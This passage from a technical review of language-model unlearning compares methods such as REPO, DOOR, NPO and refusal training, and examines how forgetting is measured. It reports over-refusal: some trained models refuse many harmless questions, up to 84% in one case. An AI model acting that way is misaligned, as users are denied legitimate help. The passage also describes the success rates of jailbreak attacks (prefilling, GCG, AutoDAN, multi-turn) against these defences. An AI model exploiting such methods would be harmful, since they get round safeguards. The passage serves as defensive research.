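If the discriminator cannot distinguish toxic from harmless representations, $q_t$ is 0.5 for every token and $L_{\mathrm{dom}}$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The token scores are a linear function of the last layer's representation, so if the toxic and harmless representations matched exactly, the next-word predictions would match too. REPO only approximates this match. Any representation that the discriminator classifies as harmless satisfies REPO's loss, so the model doesn't have to produce one particular harmless sentence, and the safe region is wider than the one for a fixed refusal.

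Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO on GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, both small models even for 2024. The table gives Gemma's average toxicity scores on prompts from a separate dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. The second column gives the scores when an attacker has optimised a string of text to make the model's internal states resemble those of the original model.

| | After unlearning | Under attack |
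|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.217 |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.358 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.439 | 0.472 |

The original score was 0.486. REPO's lead over DPO is small here, but on GPT-2 Medium the same attack raised DPO's toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660 and REPO's only from 0.206 to 0.208. All the methods left Gemma's MMLU score within about a point of its original 41.8%, but a model scoring at that level didn't have much knowledge to lose.

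Two ablations suggest that REPO's token-level design and KL term help it work. When the discriminator scored averages over several tokens instead of single tokens, the changes spread to neighbouring harmless words and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse. Replacing the token-level design and KL term with an older erasure method from image classification left GPT-2 Small with a toxicity of 0.375, against 0.191 for REPO, and worsened its predictions of ordinary text.

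### Refusal training combined with NPO

Zhao and colleagues address DPO's weakness by using separate loss terms to teach the refusal and suppress the old answer. Their method, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), adds refusal training to the NPO loss. DOOR aims to stop jailbreaks, so the old answers are harmful replies, which the researchers generated with a copy of the model they had trained to comply with harmful requests.

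The refusal half uses an unusual kind of example. The program takes a harmful request $x$, appends the first few tokens of a harmful reply $y$, and trains the model to refuse from that point:

$$L_{\mathrm{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y' \mid x, y_{<k};\theta)\right]$$

Because the cut-off $k$ is random, the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply, which is the situation a prefilling attack creates. Unlike in DPO, the weight on this term doesn't shrink when the harmful reply becomes unlikely. An ordinary retain loss on 400 general instructions preserves the model's other abilities.

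The second row of the table shows the refusal half alone, so comparing it with the DOOR row shows what NPO adds. The first four columns give the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for jailbreak prompts, and multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over a conversation.

| | Prefilling (%) | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
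|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Refusal half alone | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Refusal training accounted for most of the drop in prefilling's success, and NPO then cut the success of the two automated attacks by about another third. On Gemma-2-2B, NPO reduced GCG's success by a similar proportion, from 15.6% to 10.6%. It hardly changed prefilling's success, which was already at 1%, and multi-turn attacks succeeded slightly more often. Without the harmful openings, models became more vulnerable as the attacker's prefix got longer. NPO alone was also weak against prefilling, with results close to DPO's.

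The weighted version gives more training weight to the words that turn a reply into a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a higher probability than the original model does. This improved robustness further but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the random openings weren't yet harmful, so the model learned to break off harmless replies. The over-refusal figures for DOOR and its weighted version are identical to three decimal places on Llama and Gemma, which may be a copying error.

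None of these versions did much to stop multi-turn attacks. Only 21.3% of those attacks succeeded against the published circuit-breaker model, but 33.8% of the prefilling attacks here did, ten times the rate Zou and colleagues had measured on their own test. Zhao and colleagues say a likely reason for these versions' weak results on multi-turn attacks is that the refusal examples contained no long conversations.

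*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* also separates suppression from refusal, but without a fixed list of refusals. The model generates its own replies, and a frozen copy, prompted to treat the subject as unknown, scores each word. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. However, the copy retains the answer and tends to complete it if a reply has begun to reveal it. The method therefore blocks the first token of every name for the forgotten answer. It blocks later tokens only when the reply so far matches the start of that name, so unrelated words that share those tokens remain available.

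## How forgetting is measured and what each test favours

A language model can avoid stating a fact it was meant to forget by refusing, producing nonsense or inventing an answer. Researchers disagree about which of these counts as forgetting, and which method looks best often depends on the score they choose.

To compare the scores, imagine three models that have unlearned the same facts. The refuser declines every question about those facts, the babbler produces nonsense, and the inventor gives fluent false answers. Refusers usually come from training on a written target. Babblers come from training toward a neutral destination or from running gradient ascent too long, and inventors come from milder target-free training such as NPO with a retain loss.

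### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues based TOFU's forgetting score on probabilities instead of replies. They had GPT-4 reword each correct answer and write five false versions with the same sentence pattern. If an author writes historical fiction, a false version might name romance instead. The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} p(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{p(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

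where $\tilde a$ is the reworded correct answer, each $\hat a$ is a false one, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents give a typical probability per token, as in SimNPO. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. The formula uses a reworded answer because training inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the dataset.

Forget quality compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Let $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ be the shares of forget-set questions on which the unlearned and retrained models have a ratio of at most $r$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between them,

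$$D = \max_r |F_u(r) - F_r(r)|$$

and forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

The test gets stricter as the forget set grows. With $n$ questions, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.30 for the 40 questions about two authors and 0.10 for the 400 questions about 20 authors. A high forget quality is therefore much weaker evidence that the models match on the two-author task than on the 20-author task.

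The replies of a model trained to refuse have no effect on its forget quality. The model fails if the true answer is still much more probable than the false ones, which is common after refusal training. In that case, the low score suggests that the model still has the knowledge.

But a model can also fail when it has lost all its knowledge and can't reveal anything. Suppose maximum-entropy training worked perfectly and gave each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$. Every answer would then have a typical token probability of $1/K$, and every truth ratio would be exactly 1. The retrained model's ratios vary, so at least half of them lie on one side of 1. $D$ would therefore be at least 0.5, a clear failure on all of TOFU's forget sets.

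A model that produces gibberish can still pass a test of forgetting. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a target-free method called inverted hinge loss on 20 authors. It reached nearly ideal forget quality, but when asked about one author's father, the model repeated the word "the".

Cho and colleagues also show how much the score depends on the prepared answers. After gradient ascent on two authors, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, while the model still repeated answers from the forget set word for word. With the original answers instead of the reworded ones, it was −31.05. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model still failed TOFU's threshold of 0.05. Cho and colleagues treat the score as a false sign of success, but the example mainly shows that improvements below the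 threshold mean little.

Their alternative, FADE, samples 100 replies per question from each model and measures how probable the other model finds them:

$$\mathrm{FADE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{retrained}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{unlearned}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{unlearned}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{retrained}})$$

Models retrained with different random seeds make similar guesses. Three of them gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability between 15% and 41% as the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. After DPO with refusals, the probability was about one in a billion, and after NPO it was even lower. None of the five methods tested had a FADE score close to the score between two retrained models, and the score for gradient ascent moved further from it as training continued.

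FADE favours a model that makes up answers, provided they are the ones a retrained model would make up. This suits data removal but is the wrong test for removing a dangerous ability, because a model that reliably refuses would score badly for not guessing.

### Model utility

TOFU computes three scores on each of three question sets: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's reply and that answer, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08, while the ordinary average is 0.71.

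A model that also refuses questions about retained authors gets a very low overlap score on those questions, and its utility collapses. The utility calculation excludes the forget set, so gibberish or invented answers about forgotten authors don't lower a model's score.

Yuan and colleagues found that overlap scores can also hide damage on retained questions. One unlearned model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeated the word "work", and still got a perfect score. They therefore added token entropy, which is 1 when every token in a reply is different and 0 when they are all the same. They also added measures of meaning and factual agreement, so their utility figures aren't directly comparable with those from the original nine scores.

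### Overlap with the old answer

The usual overlap score, ROUGE-L recall, takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the recorded answer, and divides its length by that of the recorded answer. Here is how it works for the invented novelist Odalys Brennermark:

| Reply | ROUGE-L recall | Reveals the birthplace? |
|---|---|---|
| "Odalys Brennermark was born in Trieste." | 1.00 | yes |
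| "Odalys Brennermark was born in Lisbon." | 0.83 | no |
| "In the Italian port where James Joyce taught English." | 0.17 | yes |
| "I don't know." | 0 | no |
| "Narratives narratives narratives." | 0 | no |

Low overlap with the reference answer is supposed to indicate forgetting, so a model that outputs gibberish or refuses to answer gets a perfect score. A model that invents an answer does badly because it repeats the wording of the question. Yuan and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.41 on TOFU's forget set for a model retrained without that data. A method that pushes overlap to zero therefore makes the model less like one that never saw the data.

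Paraphrasing can make a model seem to have forgotten information that it still reveals. In one case from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning cut the reply's overlap with the answer from 1.00 to 0.20 and the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06, but the reply still contained the sensitive term.

Many researchers now use a language model as a judge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has the judge decide whether the reply answers the question correctly, yes or no. This catches paraphrases but gives the same score to a refusal, gibberish and an invented answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) separates them by grading both how natural a reply sounds and how far its meaning is from the old answer. Gibberish then loses points for sounding unnatural. A refusal may score higher than an invented answer, since if the old answer was "Trieste", "Lisbon" is closer to it in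 meaning than "I don't know" is.

The wording of a question also affects the result, so *Learning What to Forget* (2026) asks each question in several ways. It scores the forget set by the most revealing reply and the retain set by the average. Treating the two sets differently is sensible, because one leak can be enough to expose a secret, but a model can give one clumsy answer and still be useful.

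Researchers can also test the measures on models whose knowledge they control. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) does this for 12 measures. It checks whether each measure distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that didn't, and whether the result holds after changes such as storing the weights at lower precision.

### Multiple choice at chance

On WMDP, the software reads the model's scores for the letters A to D and takes the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer. A model that guesses at random on the 1,273 biology questions will have an accuracy between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. An accuracy far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently.

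A multiple-choice test doesn't let the refuser decline to answer. If it retains the answers, its letter scores may reveal them, even though it would decline the same questions in a conversation. The babbler scores about 25%, as does a model that always picks A. Multiple choice therefore favours methods that disrupt the model's processing of a question over methods that change what it writes.

When *Leak@k* added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to multiple-choice questions, a model trained with NPO chose this seemingly sensible refusal more than 90% of the time, but it produced gibberish when it had to answer in its own words. Multiple choice can hide this failure, and it can also miss leaks, since a model may pick the wrong letter and give away hazardous information in its explanation.

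### What repeated sampling reveals

Most of these tests examine a single reply, built by taking the most probable token at each step. Chat services usually sample tokens instead, so less probable answers sometimes appear. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) showed that models that had passed the single-reply test leaked information they were meant to have forgotten under ordinary sampling.

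The leak@k score measures the worst of $k$ sampled replies. If $S_j$ is the leakage of reply $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

If each reply independently leaks with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies leaks is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 5% chance per reply becomes $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$ over 32 replies.

To estimate the score, the program samples $n = 200$ replies to each question and counts the number $c$ that leak. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one leak is

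$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Even 200 replies without a leak don't prove that a question is safe. Under the confidence bound that Scholten and colleagues recommend, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only leak rates above about 1.5% per reply. At that rate, someone who asks 128 times has about an 85% chance of getting the answer.

The table gives leak@k for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with 20 forgotten authors and unrestricted sampling. A separate model decides whether each reply implies the correct answer. The last column shows results from the same check on retained questions, where higher is better.

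| | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=32$ | $k=128$ | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

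BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that changes how training balances forgetting and retention. Partial model collapse repeatedly trains the model on its own replies, chosen by a preference model. *Leak@k* proposes RULE, which samples replies during training and adds any leaking replies to the forget set.

The retrained model has never seen the forgotten authors, yet it appears to leak on 62% of questions after 128 attempts. Some of these apparent leaks are lucky guesses, since an author has few likely genres or birthplaces, and errors in the automatic check may account for others. *Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to forget, but BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model at every $k$. By the standard of data removal, BLUR-NPO has no excess leakage on this test, and RULE goes well beyond what the standard requires. For a real secret, such as a password, less leakage is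 still better.

The averages also don't show the large differences between questions. Under NPO, only 63% of questions leaked their answers within 32 attempts. Nearly all would have if every answer had the same 0.21 probability of leaking per reply, so some facts leak easily and others hardly at all.

On MUSE's news articles, where replies are scored by word overlap with short answers, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one reply to 0.94 with 128, and SimNPO's rose from 0.29 to 0.95. RULE's score reached 0.68, but it scored 0.20 on retained questions, compared with 0.32 for the original model.

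Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. On TOFU, it stayed almost flat with a top-p of 0.2, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 20% of the probability. A company could impose that limit on its own service, but not on people who download the weights.

Leak@k favours a model that consistently refuses over one that invents answers, because some of the invented answers will be correct. It also favours a model that produces gibberish, such as the NPO model on WMDP, which had zero leakage in its free-form replies.

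### Several questions in one prompt

All these tests ask about forgotten and retained content separately. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one question of each kind in the same prompt, in both orders. They score each answer by its similarity to the relevant reference text and by a judge's verdict, average over the two orders, and calculate

$$\mathrm{SEPS} = \max(\text{score on retained questions} - \text{score on forgotten questions},\ 0)$$

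A model that refuses everything, answers everything or produces only gibberish scores about zero. A model that invents false answers loses some of its score because those answers share words and meaning with the true ones.

Targeted and untargeted methods failed in different ways. After gradient ascent, NPO or maximum-entropy training, a model given a forgotten question and a retained question in the same prompt answered both about equally badly. When two authors were to be forgotten, maximum entropy had a forgetting score of 0.97 and a utility of 0.72 on single questions, but a SEPS of only 0.04.

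When a prompt contained two questions, models trained to refuse often answered the first, even if it was about forgotten content, and declined the second, even if it was about retained content. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to training on one question at a time, each with one fixed kind of reply. Refusal training with answer preservation did best among the existing methods, with a SEPS of 0.28 for two authors and 0.15 for 20.

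Training on mixed prompts raised the two-author score to 0.55 for refusals and 0.18 for maximum entropy. Part of the gain probably comes from training on the test's format, but these models also did better than the others on prompts with up to eight questions. The maximum-entropy version still performed poorly when the forgotten question came first.

### Second attempts and longer conversations

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave models a second attempt at WMDP's biology questions. In one version, the user asked the model to reconsider. In another, the user said when an answer was wrong, and the software removed that option. With that option gone, someone who guesses would score 50% overall, from 25% on the first attempt plus a third of the remaining 75%. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with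 gradient ascent and NPO trained without a retain loss.

| | Original | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt (%) | 66.9 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 25 |
| After a request to reconsider (%) | 65.5 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 26.8 | 25 |
| After removal of the wrong answer (%) | 83.1 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 50 |
| Second attempts that were correct (%) | 48.9 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 36.8 | 33 |
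| MMLU, single questions (%) | 57.4 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 55.2 | 25 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, the models still had much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost on the first attempt. Their MMLU scores were also close to chance, so their first answers weren't evidence that they had forgotten biology in particular. Training may have made them worse at choosing an answer letter while leaving much of the underlying knowledge intact.

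Pan and Wang suggest that RMU may look robust because it makes the model rigid. When the user said an answer was wrong but the software still allowed it, the RMU model changed its answer only 18% of the time. But rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because the model barely beat chance when it had to choose another option.

RMU had a different weakness. Its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation about the forgotten biology, but rose to about 61% after one about sociology. A test that never mixes subjects would not detect this. The study covers only two models, both with fewer than ten billion weights. It uses only multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about refusals in ordinary conversation.

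### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

When a model unlearns dangerous knowledge, the hardest questions it should still answer may be about the same subject as the forget set. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. They trained models on both kinds, then made them unlearn the harmful examples. A judge scored replies to harmful questions for harm and replies to harmless questions for helpfulness. Contextual separation is the helpfulness score minus the harm score.

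| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless examples and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless examples only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

This test penalises damage to harmless answers, so a model does badly if it produces nonsense about a whole concept or refuses to discuss it. Gradient ascent got its low harm score largely by ruining the harmless answers too. RMU's separation improved with model size, from 0.26 on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 0.53 on one with 32 billion, while SimNPO's levelled off at 0.41.

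The refusal-trained model had higher separation than every unlearning method, but the comparison favours it. It started from the base model, so it never learned the harmful answers, and it saw refusals to all the harmful prompts during training. None of the four unlearning methods tested had a written target. Kale and Harris also used the same untuned settings throughout, so better settings could change the ranking.

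Pairing harmful and harmless questions by concept affects the overall score less than one would expect from the design. Every concept has equal numbers of each, so the overall separation is just the difference between two averages, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. The scores for individual concepts are more informative. On Llama, all four methods separated harmful from harmless questions well for encryption and poorly for automation, so the concept mattered more than the method.

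### The smallest fair set of tests

Four tests would be enough to compare the outputs of models trained with the three kinds of objective. Determining whether the content remains in those models would still require further training and attacks on the weights.

1. **Sampled replies to forget-set questions.** Ask each question in several wordings, sample many replies, and have a judge sort them into leaks, refusals, false answers and nonsense. Report all four shares, along with leak@k. Score a model that never saw the content in the same way, where one exists, to show how many apparent leaks are lucky guesses.
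2. **Multiple choice with a second attempt.** Use the correct chance level for each attempt, and report MMLU in the same format to check that the model can still choose a letter.
3. **Closely related harmless questions.** Ask them alone, in the same prompt as a forgotten question, and after a conversation about the forgotten subject. Sort these replies in the same way, so that refusals and nonsense both count as damage.
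4. **Distance from a retrained model.** Use this only for data removal, with FADE or with forget quality on a large forget set.

Researchers should tune every method to the same leak rate before comparing the damage. Otherwise a method can appear to do less damage only because it has forgotten less. They also have to decide beforehand how to value replies that don't leak. A hospital might accept a refusal but not an invented drug dose, whereas someone who wants to hide the deletion would prefer a plausible guess.

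## Whether a wider safe region means a smaller distribution shift

Target-free training accepts far more replies than refusal training, so its defenders can argue that it changes a model less, because the model can move to the nearest acceptable behaviour. Part of this argument is a theorem, but few experiments have directly tested whether real training runs follow it.

### The nearest acceptable distribution

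Take a single forget-set question. Let $p$ be the original model's probability distribution over whole replies, and let $A$ be the set of replies that an objective accepts. Write $d(A)$ for the smallest KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ among all distributions $q$ that put their whole probability on $A$. The claim is that if a larger set $B$ contains $A$, then $d(B) \le d(A)$. The proof takes two lines:

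1. Let $q_A$ be the distribution on $A$ that is nearest to $p$. Because $B$ contains $A$, $q_A$ is also a distribution on $B$.
2. $d(B)$ is the minimum over all distributions on $B$, including $q_A$, so $d(B) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_A \,\|\, p) = d(A)$.

There is also an exact formula for the distance, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, both prove. For any $q$ on $A$,

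$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log p(A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_A)$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability that the original model gives an acceptable reply, and $p_A$ is the original distribution with the unacceptable replies removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. The last term is zero only when $q = p_A$. So the nearest acceptable model keeps the original model's relative probabilities for all acceptable replies, and its distance from the original is $-\log p(A)$.

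Suppose a model answers a harmful request 60% of the time, deflects it 25% of the time, refuses 5% of the time and does something else in the remaining 10%. A developer wants to cut harmful answers to 1%. Scaling up the other three kinds of reply costs

$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.40} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.60} \approx 0.86 \text{ nats}$$

If the developer instead requires 99% refusals, and the last 1% keeps its original proportions, the cost is

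$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.91 \text{ nats}$$

The same calculation works for regions in between:

| Replies that must make up 99% | Original probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except a harmful answer | 40% | 0.86 |
| Deflections or refusals | 30% | 1.14 |
| Deflections | 25% | 1.32 |
| Refusals | 5% | 2.91 |

The minimum distance depends on how likely the original model was to give an acceptable reply, so accepting more replies helps little if they were all improbable. Requiring deflections shifts the distribution less than half as far as requiring refusals, although each is only one kind of reply. If an objective also accepts a trillion strings of gibberish that the original model would produce, in total, once in a billion replies, the minimum distance hardly changes. Much of the extra width of a target-free objective comes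 from such unlikely strings. A narrow target can require only a small shift if the model often gives that reply already. An unusual target can require a very large one, such as about 6.9 nats if the model must always give a fixed sentence that had an original probability of 0.1%.

The theorem is also limited to cases where one region contains the other. The region that a target-free objective accepts includes refusals, so the theorem covers the comparison between those two. It can't be used to rank refusals against equal probability for every token, because neither region contains the other.

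### Why training may end up somewhere else

The theorem gives the nearest acceptable distribution, but training may not end there. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, and even its early steps make the likeliest alternatives more probable relative to the others, whereas rescaling would keep the ratios between them fixed. The circuit-breaker loss has a cut-off beyond which it stops pushing on the representations, but this does not steer the outputs to the nearest acceptable ones.

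Reinforcement learning comes closer to finding the nearest acceptable distribution. The model samples its own replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If acceptable replies earn 1 and all others earn 0, each step moves the model towards its current distribution with the unacceptable replies removed and the rest rescaled. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that these steps converge to the nearest acceptable distribution under certain conditions on the set of distributions the model can represent. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions.

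How the training program samples replies can matter even when the accepted set stays the same. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others. In one condition, they trained on correct answers sampled from the original model. These answers are draws from the rescaled distribution, which is the nearest one according to the theorem. Llama-3.2-1B trained this way on MMLU questions lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 0.3 points under reinforcement learning, which also accepted any correct answer.

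Chen, Razin and colleagues say the difference arises because reinforcement learning draws fresh answers from the current model at every step. Drawing new answers only at the start of each epoch still prevented much of the loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) reports a similar result for safety training. With the same amount of data, models balanced safety and reasoning better when they learned from their current replies than from a fixed set they had written earlier.

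A wide region can also let training settle on behaviour that nobody wants. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 models forget ten subjects from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, and varied which replies were rewarded. Their widest reward accepted any reply without certain forbidden terms, the same criterion as in PURGE, a method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes. Another accepted only refusals, and a third used a language model to reward useful answers about the broader topic.

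With the widest reward, the 1.5-billion-weight model refused or avoided the question in 99% of its replies. The 7-billion-weight model usually gave a broad answer, but half of its replies still revealed the content in other words. The reward for useful broad answers cut the larger model's leakage to 2% of replies, and 98% of its replies gave a broad answer. These figures are medians over the ten subjects. Accepting more replies therefore did not by itself keep a model close to its earlier behaviour, and the small model moved to refusals although the reward also accepted other replies.

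These experiments also offer some support for the width argument. On the 3-billion-weight model, scores on neighbouring knowledge fell by 0.073 with the widest reward and by 0.129 with the refusal reward. But the ranges across subjects overlap heavily, and the widest reward may have done less damage because it removed less: 33% of its replies to held-out questions still leaked, against none for the refusal reward. All these runs also started from a model already trained to give broad answers, so refusals were further from its existing behaviour.

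### Shift on forgotten questions and damage elsewhere

Even if training did reach the nearest distribution, the theorem covers only replies to forget-set questions. A developer who wants to preserve a model's other abilities needs to know how much its replies to other questions change. The same weights produce both sets of replies, so the changes are connected, but a small shift in one set doesn't guarantee a small shift in the other.

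Shenfeld and colleagues found a strong connection in a small image classifier. They first trained it on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits as even or odd and recognising pieces of clothing. It had ten digit labels, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone, in several ways:

- Reinforcement learning accepted any label of the right parity.
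- One supervised version used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones.
- A third supervised version used the correct distribution of labels nearest to the classifier's original predictions.

At the same accuracy on digits, reinforcement learning preserved more of the clothing task than either arbitrary labelling. This is the closest existing test of width, because each arbitrary labelling allows only one distribution and reinforcement learning allows many. But the nearest-labels version, which also trained towards one fixed distribution, preserved the most. A wide region seems to have helped only because it let training find a nearby solution, and it was unnecessary when the researchers supplied that solution directly.

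Across all these runs, a curve based on the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much of the clothing task the classifier lost. Changes in weights or internal activations explained at most 58%. This is a reason not to judge representation-based methods by how far they move activations. For Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics, science or tool use, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in how much ability the model lost.

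Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on its own MMLU answers, with a KL divergence of 39.3, but only 28.9 points after training on a larger model's answers, with a KL divergence of 48.4. When the same model learned an arithmetic puzzle by reinforcement learning, its KL divergence was 70.6 and its other abilities didn't decline. KL divergences from different tasks aren't fully comparable, since longer replies tend to produce larger totals, but that doesn't explain the MMLU result, because both runs used the same task.

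Both papers studied teaching models new skills rather than removing old knowledge. Reinforcement learning and imitation may also differ in ways that KL divergence on the new task doesn't capture, so neither paper establishes that reducing the shift on forget-set questions protects the model's other knowledge and skills.

### Reasoning lost to refusal training

The most dramatic evidence that written targets can do damage comes from models that reason at length before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other, taken from SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three difficult math and science tests, and the share of harmful questions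 that got a harmful answer.

| s1.1-32B | Reasoning (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The large difference in reasoning comes with an equally large difference in safety, so the experiment doesn't compare the datasets at equal forgetting. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a graduate-level science test by eight points and made the model slightly more harmful. Both datasets also have written targets, so the experiment varies the length and style of the text but not the number of acceptable replies to a question. Since the training data contained only harmful questions, a model trained on DirectRefusal could also have learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics.

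Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, kept the written targets but made them closer to what the model itself would write. They asked the model to put each chain of reasoning and reply into its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained on the result as usual. Before safety training, the model they used, s1.1-7B, had a reasoning score of 57.8% and gave safe replies 38.3% of the time.

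| Dataset | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rewritten text (%) | Safe replies, original text (%) | Safe replies, rewritten text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT row is the most useful because both versions reached the same safety score. Both versions had one target text per question, so the region was equally narrow, but the model kept twice as much reasoning ability when the text was in its own words. This is good evidence that the closeness of the target matters, but it isn't evidence about the effect of width.

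Xie and colleagues also compared replies to 500 mathematics problems before and after safety training. Adding more unmodified safety data made the replies less similar and lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total held at 600 examples, raising the rewritten share from 0% to 100% made the replies more similar and raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Unlike most of this research, the experiment measures shift on prompts where the model's behavior should stay the same. But text similarity is a rough substitute for KL divergence, and the aligned models often repeated phrases from the safety data. Refusing to answer a mathematics problem also lowers both similarity and accuracy, so refusals may explain part of the correlation between them.

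The amount of damage also depends on which weights training can change. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models using only small LoRA adapters, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, by about four points, and that of the 4-billion-weight model by only 0.2. Over-refusal remained severe, with the smallest model refusing 84% of harmless test questions and the larger one 32%.

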